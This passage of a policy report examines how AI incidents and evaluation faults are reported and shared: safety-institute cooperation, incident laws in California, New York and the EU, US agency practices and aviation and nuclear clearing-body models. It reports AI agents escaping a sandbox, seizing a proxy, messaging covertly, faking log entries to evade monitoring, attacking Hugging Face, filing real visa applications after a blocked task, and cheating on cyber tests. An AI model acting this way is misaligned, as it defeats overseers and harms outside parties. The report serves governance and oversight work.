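Access to models is just as unequal. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that a good evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and regular conversations with the developer's engineers. Developers grant this access voluntarily, and Adan and colleagues share Thurnherr's worry that wider sharing will make developers less willing to grant it. An institute can't easily repeat another's test without the same version of the model. If UK AISI's only warning had been "Mythos 5 does this with its filters off", an institute that can't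 switch the filters off could have done little with it.

This limits what the joint exercises can teach, because members have to practise on models that everyone can use, and these are usually weaker than the ones that cause most concern. For example, testing the two open models of 2025 could not have shown how Mythos 5 would behave with an internet connection.

### What smaller institutes can offer

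When institutes exchange favours, one with no unreleased models and few engineers has little to offer. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls Kenya's part in the language exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenya graded and analysed the Kiswahili answers, but Singapore ran the models and built the tools. Kenya did not choose the models or define the measures, and there is no record that it had the right to repeat the test.

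The criticism is fair when it comes to control, because an institute that only grades answers never sees the settings and so cannot discover a fault like the one in Singapore's maths test. But Kenya had native speakers, whom the larger institutes needed. The errors in the automatic grades were found only because native speakers read the answers, and more computing power would not have replaced them. Kenya also had a larger role in July 2025, when it wrote ten fraud tasks, along with their tools, and helped analyse the hacking transcripts.

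Members can also take part in other ways that don't require a large testing team. Australia drew on researchers from five outside organisations, including a university and two security companies, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a smaller test that Singapore and South Korea ran by themselves on whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer-service work. With only two partners, each can design more of the test.

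### China and other countries outside the network

China is the most important non-member. It has developers close to the frontier, and evaluators elsewhere can download and test many of their models. Before the first meeting, Adan and colleagues suggested, as a compromise, letting Chinese researchers or university centres join particular working groups without a vote or full access to shared material. They also named the United Arab Emirates as another non-member with advanced AI development. The announcement of the San Francisco meeting called the ten members "initial", but no others had joined by July 2026.

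The US government's view of the network makes Chinese membership unlikely for now. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence" as the aims of CAISI's participation. Adding members would also increase the risk of leaks, as it would in the Frontier Model Forum, but that risk matters little for warnings about faulty graders.

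Chinese evaluators can read such warnings because the network publishes its findings, but they do not take part in the exchange of code and logs that uncovered Singapore's fault. If a Chinese institute found a similar fault in a benchmark that everyone uses, the network would have no regular way to hear about it.

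## Reporting to governments and getting lessons back

A law can require a developer to tell a government about a failure that the developer would rather keep quiet. Other organisations learn from the report only if the law covers the right kind of event and the authority passes on something they can use. The laws in California, New York and the EU deal mainly with getting reports to the authority and contain little about what happens to them afterwards.

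### The laws in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under this law, frontier developers that discover a "critical safety incident" have 15 days to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The statute, as enacted in 2025, recognises four kinds of incident:

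- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

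A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill limited some categories to events that actually result in harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

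New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The final version largely adopts California's definitions but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that the law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them, when an agent's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also think the law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

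The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. Companies can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which sets a separate deadline for each kind of incident.

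| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm | Largely the same | Serious harm, disruption or breach of rights. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
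| Tests and internal use | Both can count, but deception does not if the test was designed to elicit it | Largely the same | Unclear for a model that is not yet on the market |
| Near misses | Only as serious deception | Largely the same | No separate duty, but a report on a serious incident should include related near-miss data |
| Who sees the report | The Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies | A new state office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
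| What the authority must publish | A yearly summary with anonymous, aggregated information, from January 2027 | Yearly reports | Nothing about individual incidents or their lessons |

The EU has the best arrangement for finding the causes of incidents. Under the Code, a developer sends a first report by the deadline, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report should analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed. But the AI Office must keep trade secrets confidential and has no duty to turn these analyses into advice for other developers.

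California must publish a summary of the reports it receives, but the summary is unlikely to help anyone fix a test. There are so few frontier developers that the state would have to remove most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous, and if no event meets the reporting threshold in a given year, there is nothing to summarise. The state cannot share individual reports with other developers or evaluators, and the reports are exempt from its public records law.

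Some information can reach California in other ways. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page quotes a requirement that large developers send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. A developer might mention in these summaries that its agents kept getting around controls, but the summaries are also confidential. The California Legislature also protected whistleblowers who in good faith report a specific and substantial danger to the public. However, the amendments removed contractors from these protections, so an engineer at an outside evaluation supplier who noticed an open internet connection would probably not be covered.

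### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

At a state hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, as Mission Local (2026) reported. A spokesperson for the office added that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Most of the categories clearly don't apply. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The deception category comes closer to applying. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the statute's wording seems to exclude only evaluations designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Agents faked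 some entries in their own records, which looks like an attempt to get around monitoring. The state could still reasonably conclude that this did not show a materially increased risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But a developer has to make that judgement itself before the state hears about the event, and it has an interest in finding no such risk.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If companies rarely have a reportable event, the state can't easily tell whether a company that files no reports is complying.

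The breach fits the EU rules better because the Code names serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to share lessons across the industry. So other developers learned about the breach from OpenAI's public announcement.

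Shorter deadlines would have made little difference to that announcement. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20 and told the public a day later, sooner than any of the three laws would have required it to tell an authority. Reports of the earlier warning signs could have been more useful. The table below shows when each report would have been due under the EU deadline for cybersecurity breaches, if each event had been reportable from the day OpenAI noticed it.

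| What OpenAI noticed | California, 15 days | EU, 5 days | New York, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 25: models exchanged messages through a shared software repository | June 9 | May 30 | May 28 |
| June 27: a monitoring alert about the hacking test | July 12 | July 2 | June 30 |
| July 5: agents had taken control of the proxy | July 20 | July 10 | July 8 |
| July 20: OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | August 4 | July 25 | July 23 |

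The agents escaped on July 8. Even under California's long deadline, an authority would have known about the shared repository four weeks earlier. A report about the proxy would have come too late in California, but in New York it could have arrived on the day of the escape. Other developers would have benefited only if the authority had passed the reports on, and none of the three laws requires it to do so within days.

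The deadlines also start only when a company discovers the incident or learns that its model was involved. According to TechRadar's opinion piece, the false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A 72-hour deadline would have started only after that. For incidents like this, better searching of logs would speed up reporting more than a shorter deadline would.

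### What the US agencies recommended in October 2026

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. NIST's part came from CAISI, which by then had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

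National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) defines a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. A control near miss falls short of an incident but creates an imminent or "reasonably foreseeable" risk of one. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action, so it is not a control incident if an outsider tricks an agent with hidden instructions.

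These definitions cover much more than California's. As Hoefer notes, an event can be a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the developer. OpenAI's agents taking over the proxy on July 5 would therefore have qualified before any of them reached the internet. Hoefer's own example comes from Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, and when the practice copy failed to load, it found the real one. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department between May and August. Nobody was injured, so California's law would not have applied, but the model had clearly left its intended task. (It is also another case of an agent with a blocked task looking for a way round.)

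The breaches in Irregular's tests are a little harder to classify, but they would probably count. The definition includes implicit limits on a task, and the agencies give exploiting a weakness introduced by human error as an example. One could still argue that the models were following instructions when they attacked a real company that shared the target's name. A faulty grader would not count, because a test can measure the wrong thing without any agent crossing a boundary.

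The agencies' advice on evidence addresses several problems that METR had when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face:

| METR's problem | What the agencies recommend |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so METR could not run it | Preserve the model's weights and intermediate versions as far as the investigation needs them |
| The transcripts lacked times for individual actions | Keep time-stamped logs that are sufficient to reconstruct what the agent did |
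| Agents had faked some entries | Make the logs tamper-resistant and keep agents away from them |
| METR used one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the transcripts | Have humans verify key facts, and cross-check with models from another family |

METR reported in August and the agencies published in October, so the lesson may have reached other organisations quickly through government. The timing may also be a coincidence, since NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May and keeping good logs is standard advice in cybersecurity.

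After an incident, the organisation should analyse the root cause, strengthen its controls and check that they would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. It should also write an after-action report and document any remaining risk. If the incident happened during training, the repair should not teach the model to hide the behaviour. The National Law Review article suggests preparing after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to protect legal privilege. If companies do this without writing a separate technical account, other evaluators may never see the findings.

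The agencies then recommend three kinds of communication. Organisations should notify those whose systems the agent compromised and share timelines, transcripts and lessons with the other companies involved, including evaluation suppliers. They should meet any legal reporting duties, then voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. They should also inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Including suppliers is an improvement, because none of the three laws' reporting channels covers them. A developer that followed this advice would have sent Irregular the evidence of the open connection along with any report to the government.

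TechRadar's article criticises the document for leaving out the organisations that agents attack. This is partly fair, because the document contains little to help a company protect itself against someone else's agent. But it does advise developers to notify victims, including those whose systems were used only to reach another target.

All of this is voluntary. The National Law Review article predicts that courts and insurers may eventually treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. That would give companies more reason to keep better records than to send them to the government.

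It is also unclear what CAISSI could do with the reports. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The centre may therefore struggle to analyse confidential transcripts and return advice, and a company might wonder who else in government would read them.

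Lessons are more likely to reach other organisations through a group that NIST plans to set up for people who manage AI incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that members would exchange lessons and help shape future guidance. NIST also plans to study how incident reports should handle technical evidence. It is considering a separate part of its main incident-response guide for misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions that may cause harm. That part might cover some failures of method.

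### The White House task force's reporting process

The White House is designing a different process, which may become mandatory. On October 4, President Trump established the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. A few days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the task force announced that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. It had no reporting process at that point, so it was unclear what developers should send or to whom.

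The task force formally adopted its charter at a meeting in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. At the same meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way for developers to tell federal officials about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer expects this process to cover a wider range of events than the agencies' practices do, including jailbreaks, which need a human attacker.

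On October 17, Clayton said the task force was considering mandatory reporting. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) also reports that the task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. If that period began when Trump established the task force, the recommendations are due by February 1, 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter message to developers: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

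In November, the task force seemed more interested in encouraging companies to report. At a meeting on November 12, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language account based on Bloomberg, reports that officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report serious ones.

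It is unclear from the two accounts whether this relief would cover AI developers whose own agents attack someone, or mainly the companies under attack. The difference matters in the Hugging Face incident, where the attacker and the victim were both AI companies. A temporary limit would also give developers little assurance, since a lawsuit over an incident can begin long after 12 months.

The task force met again on December 3 with companies that had signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists new dates for hiring external auditors, announcing internal controls and having board committees review compliance, but none for a reporting process. Two months after telling developers to disclose immediately, the task force had apparently not published the form, the threshold for reporting or the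 rules on who would see a report. A Senate bill would separately require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

### GovAI's recommendations and the Forum's objection

Zaheed Kara argues in a GovAI brief that existing rules do not reliably lead companies to report incidents, investigate them independently or use them to improve safety across the industry. Kara cites as evidence that the public learned about recent cases from researchers, companies, victims and government evaluators, and makes seven recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 paper is more cautious about mandatory reporting, though it does not discuss every point in the brief.

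| GovAI's recommendation | Conflict with the Forum's position |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Direct. The Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for them |
| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Possible, if this makes many minor events reportable |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Possible, mainly for near misses |
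| Make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its source | None obvious |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | None obvious |
| Pilot safe harbours to encourage early, candid reports | None. The Forum also wants legal protection for sharing |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and make sure lessons reach the industry | Little on the aim, but GovAI wants follow-up by requirement and the Forum prefers voluntary sharing |

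The Forum has two practical objections to broad reporting duties. Authorities could receive so many reports that they miss the serious ones. And if a company has to state the cause by a short deadline, before it knows what the cause is, its first report will be unreliable.

The EU Code already handles deadlines reasonably well by letting a company report quickly that an agent left its test environment and explain the cause weeks later. OpenAI's first explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face differed from METR's later one, so an authority should expect early reports to be wrong about why an agent acted. The first report could be limited to what happened, who was affected and any immediate warning for others.

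Whether an authority would receive too many reports depends on how a reportable incident is defined. UK AISI found that every model it had checked tried to cheat on some of its cyber tests, so a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm an authority with routine cases. Serious events are much rarer. A TechRadar writer estimates that agents at four developers took unauthorised actions in more than 80 cases disclosed or documented between July and October. Even if all of those were reportable, an authority would receive about 20 a month, which a small team could read. Near misses that companies have never disclosed would add an unknown number.

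A reporting duty limited to near misses in which an agent got past a real security control would cover the takeover of OpenAI's proxy but not ordinary cheating. The agencies' definitions are a starting point, but "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" would need examples, because companies would otherwise interpret them differently. Such a duty seems better than leaving all near misses to voluntary sharing. The Forum's members have had a voluntary channel since March 2025, and there is no public evidence that any of OpenAI's warnings from May to July reached the other companies through it.

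The Forum's strongest point is that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Lawmakers could avoid this by making the duty depend only on the event. A company would then have to report an agent's escape whether or not it had told a competitor. Its message to a competitor could still be evidence that it knew about the escape, which is one reason GovAI's safe harbour belongs in the same law.

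The Forum is probably right to prefer voluntary channels for failures of method. A legal duty to report every faulty test would be hard to define and might discourage assessors from looking for faults. But GovAI's recommendation that lessons should reach the rest of the industry could still help with these failures. If an investigation of an escape also revealed a misleading prompt or an impossible task, the authority could pass on that finding, even though nobody would have had to report it on its own.

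### Singapore's proposal for an international pilot

A report to California or the EU does not automatically reach an evaluator in another country. On October 28, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries and organisations try exchanging incident reports in a small pilot. He made the proposal at an online meeting on frontier AI safety, hosted by Finland and Norway and attended by 22 countries and the European Commission.

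According to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*, participants in the pilot would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. Wong wants to learn from practical difficulties before anyone builds a larger international system.

He also wants reports from governments and businesses that use AI models, because they encounter failures and near misses that developers may not see. He acknowledged that these cases may not meet any legal threshold. For example, a hospital might notice that an agent had tried to reach a system outside its task, but not know about similar attempts during the developer's tests. If both were reported under a common category, someone could connect them.

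Agreeing on categories will be difficult because jurisdictions classify the same event differently. The attack on Hugging Face fell below California's threshold, but it was a cybersecurity breach under the EU Code and a control incident under the US definition. If each country sent the pilot only what its own law defines as an incident, the others could infer very little from a missing report. The participants could instead exchange a short description of what the agent did, which control failed and what others should check, whether or not their own law counts the event as an incident.

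The proposal, as reported, had no participant list, host or start date, and it is unclear whether any country has since agreed to join. Confidentiality could be an early obstacle. For example, the EU's AI Office may hold a detailed analysis that it cannot freely give to Singapore. Companies could volunteer their own reports, or an authority could remove the protected details and share only the recommended check. Removing those details would take staff time, and someone would have to decide what is safe to send.

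## A neutral body that collects and returns lessons

Singapore's pilot would need someone to handle the reports. In some dangerous industries, a clearing body does this. It is a neutral organisation that collects reports, removes identifying details, analyses the reports and returns lessons to all members. Singapore's prime minister gave aviation as his example, according to The Straits Times. The Frontier Model Forum mentions aviation and nuclear power as industries to learn from. Its private exchange makes it a partial clearing body for six developers.

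US aviation and the nuclear industry share lessons in nearly opposite ways. In US aviation, individuals report in confidence to an agency that can't make anyone act on the lessons. Nuclear operators report as companies, know which plant each report came from, and send inspectors to check whether other plants have applied the lessons.

### Pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

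The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which researches aviation but cannot punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since, and the FAA pays for it.

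Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send in reports. At least two analysts who have worked in aviation read each one. They can phone the reporter with questions, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start. Then they remove names and other identifying details and send the reporter proof of filing, after which NASA has no record of who wrote the report. If it describes an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. Other lessons appear in a monthly newsletter and a public database.

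The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it. If it learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation. But it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported within ten days, didn't act deliberately and had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. They are close to the narrow safe harbour discussed earlier for AI companies.

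The ASRS received about 5,000 reports a year at first and has recently received roughly 100,000 a year, or about 400 every working day. More people now know about the system and trust it, so the increase doesn't mean that flying has become more dangerous. Because people choose whether to report, the totals can't show how common a problem is.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and a misleading instrument led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was not damaged, because it was running at low power and the operators noticed the problem after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send clearer instructions to other plants, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same type of valve stuck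 open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

The accident damaged the whole industry. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an opinion piece from October 2026. In December 1979, the US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund through membership fees.

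Plants send INPO reports of equipment failures, human errors and near misses. INPO's staff write up the events that could happen elsewhere, and for the most serious ones they add recommendations that every plant is expected to carry out. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other operators spends roughly two weeks at each plant and checks, among other things, whether the plant has acted on those recommendations. INPO grades the plant and gives the results to its chief executive. The grades are confidential, but other chief executives hear about them at a yearly meeting. The industry's mutual insurer takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

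After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989. It works in much the same way, with reports, recommendations and peer reviews. The peer reviews now take place about every four years.

Peer pressure has limits, and at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's had little effect until a regulator stepped in. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years. In 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then complained directly to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

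### Did accidents become rarer?

In the early 1980s, a typical US reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, most had no automatic shutdowns in a given year. Aviation has also become far safer since the 1970s. It is much harder to tell how much sharing lessons contributed to these improvements.

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether INPO made reactors safer. US commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) before Three Mile Island, and have run for roughly 4,500 since without another core melting. But even if the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would have had about a one in ten chance of falling in the first 500. The comparison is also biased against the earlier period, because the operators founded INPO in response to the accident, so the years before INPO were bound to include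 it.

Automatic shutdowns are common enough to count, but several things changed at once after 1979: the regulator tightened its rules, operators trained on better simulators, and companies gained experience with their reactors. In aviation, the regulator responded to the 1974 crash by requiring large airliners to carry equipment that warns the crew when they are too close to the ground. That requirement and the ASRS arrived within about two years of each other, so the later fall in such crashes can't show which helped more.

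The best evidence comes from particular cases in which a report led to a corrected chart or a repaired valve. These cases show that lessons were passed on, although nobody can count how many crashes this prevented. There have also been clear failures. For example, WANO's reviews did not prepare Fukushima Daiichi for the 2011 tsunami, partly because they focused more on how people ran a plant than on its design. WANO has since widened the scope of its reviews.

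### What AI could borrow

An AI clearing body could follow NASA in being independent of the regulator and employing analysts with practical experience. It could also send urgent alerts before completing its analysis. Removing names would protect developers less well than it protects pilots, because there are far fewer developers. If each yes-or-no detail in a report halves the number of possible senders, it takes 17 details to identify one of 100,000 pilots but only three to identify one of six developers. A competitor might be able to identify the developer just from knowing that the model was still in training, the supplier was outside the company and the test involved hacking.

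INPO's approach suits a small industry better, because it doesn't depend on anonymity. Its members know who reported what and promise to keep it among themselves. A body for AI could do the same, removing names only from what it shares outside its membership. Because there are few developers, its analysts could also study every case closely. The rate estimated from the disclosures of summer 2026 is about 20 serious cases a month, whereas NASA receives 8,000 reports a month, too many to study that way.

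Rivalry is a bigger obstacle, because AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. In 1979, most American electricity companies were local monopolies, so a plant in Ohio lost nothing when one in Pennsylvania ran better. Airlines compete as well, but reports to the ASRS come from individuals, who don't need their employer's approval. AI engineers could report in the same way, but the FAA's bargain would not help them because they have no licence to suspend. They would instead need protection from being fired or sued for revealing secrets.

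AI systems also change much faster than reactors, which run for decades. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, so speed matters more than completeness. Some lessons stay relevant longer than others, though. A jailbreak may stop working with the next model, but an unintended internet connection will still be dangerous.

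Finally, AI has not had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island. Live Science's article claims that the largest AI companies increasingly understand, as nuclear operators came to, that one firm's recklessness can harm them all. The incidents of 2026 led to lawsuits, hearings and a White House task force, but they killed nobody, and customers did not abandon the industry. The article also warns against taking the nuclear comparison too far, since algorithms are harder to count than nuclear material and model weights are easier to hide than a power plant.

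### One possible design

No existing body does all of this for AI. The last column of the table is a suggestion based on the two older systems and the incidents of 2026.

| | ASRS | INPO | A body for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals | Plant operators | Developers, evaluation suppliers, government institutes and individual staff |
| Who removes names | NASA's analysts | Members know the source, so names can stay | The body's own staff, before anything leaves the membership |
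| Who analyses | People with aviation experience | Permanent staff, with help from other plants | Permanent staff who know both AI and security |
| Who receives lessons | Anyone, with urgent alerts to those who can fix the hazard | Members | Whoever can fix the fault, then members, then the public where safe |
| Who pays | The FAA | Members | Members, with some public money |

Suppliers have to be members, because a warning like the one about Irregular's tests should reach the supplier first. The analysts who handle at least the most sensitive reports should not be on loan from developers, because they would return to their employers knowing rivals' weaknesses. INPO can borrow staff from its members more easily, because little that a reactor operator learns at another plant would help win customers.

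If six companies provide all of the body's funding, any of them can threaten to leave when an analysis embarrasses it. Government money would reduce this risk, but companies might fear that the government would ask to see the reports in return. The FAA pays for the ASRS and never learns who the reporters are, so government funding doesn't have to come with access to reporters' identities. Gekker and colleagues suggest charging membership fees and linking access to a duty to report, so that a company can't take lessons without contributing any.

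In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier developers that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. Because their own money would be at stake, members would have a reason to care about each other's test environments, much as nuclear operators care about each other's plants. But insurance works best when losses are independent and spread over many members. The fault in Irregular's tests affected four of the Forum's six members, so a mutual insurer covering those six could have faced four claims at once.

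### How sharing was ranked second

In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues, mainly researchers at Irregular and the research organisation RAND, published an agenda for AI security. It ranks "information and incident sharing" second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI. This ranking supports a clearing body less strongly than it appears to.

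The researchers drew up a list of 60 possible projects from five interviews. Then 14 experts from industry, government and civil society met at a workshop, added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. The descriptions of the ratings implied very unequal steps, so the researchers converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, which made a single 5 count as much as ten 4s.

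Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

The extra 1 stands for the new project, which would share the credit with those already under way. Finally, the researchers took the top ten projects on each measure and merged three similar ones into "information and incident sharing".

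| Original project | Importance | Rank in importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence about threats with AI developers | 46.75 | 2nd | 0.14 |
| Better organisations for sharing across industry and government, such as an AI centre | 37.89 | 7th | 0.08 |
| Protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | Outside the top ten | 0.59 |

Second place thus belongs to intelligence sharing, in which a government might warn a developer about foreign spies, and which has little to do with faulty tests. The project closest to a clearing body came seventh. If the merged item had received the average of its three parts, about 39, it would have ranked fifth.

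Even these ranks depend on very few ratings. Participants could skip projects, and only one set of ratings matches the clearing body's published average: three fives, four fours, a three and a two, from nine people. If one of the people who gave it a four had given it a five, its average would have been 47.89 and it would have ranked first. The paper acknowledges that its groups were small and that its conversion may exaggerate extreme ratings.

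Writing common protocols for incidents scored about seven times higher on cost-effectiveness than building an organisation. This suggests starting with the protocols, which a clearing body would need anyway.

Irregular sells security assessments to developers, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could increase demand for them. It does not list information sharing among those recommendations. RAND also had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

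### The proposed AI centre

The paper's preferred model is an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a body through which organisations in one industry exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Banks, hospitals and energy companies already have such centres. Gekker and colleagues call these centres effective but give no figures.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already asked the Department of Homeland Security to set up an information-sharing centre for AI, or "AI-ISAC", with CAISI and the White House's cyber director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the cybersecurity agency CISA described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues still listed an AI centre as something to build.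 There seems to have been no announcement of its opening by December 2026.

The new centre might not have helped evaluators much if it had opened. The Action Plan describes its purpose as sharing information about threats to AI security, which would cover a warning about a hacker but probably not one about a broken grader. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the centre for the information technology industry, argues that the existing centres should do the work instead. IT-ISAC is one of them, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its members already have channels they trust, and it may well be right about cyberattacks that use AI. Lessons about testing AI models need analysts who understand evaluations, and a few dozen of them at one new organisation would be more useful than one or two at each old one.

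Legal protection is another weak point. Such a centre would partly rely on the cyber information-sharing law that was about to expire again. Riley reports in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that the defence bill that would extend it passed the House by only 216 votes to 212, and that an attempt to advance the Senate's version failed in July. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reports that the Department of Homeland Security has also revived a council in which infrastructure companies discuss threats with the government, but without the liability protections that participants had valued in its predecessor. CISA, which gave the February update on the AI centre, has been missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its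 AI task force*, cites experts who think the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

### What the government built instead

The government can move faster, as it did with software flaws. AI models were finding these flaws more quickly than people could sort them, and on June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for them. The White House (2026) announced its launch in July under the name Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle collects the findings, checks them, removes duplicates and helps to get the most urgent flaws fixed. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run Gold Eagle together, and participation is voluntary.

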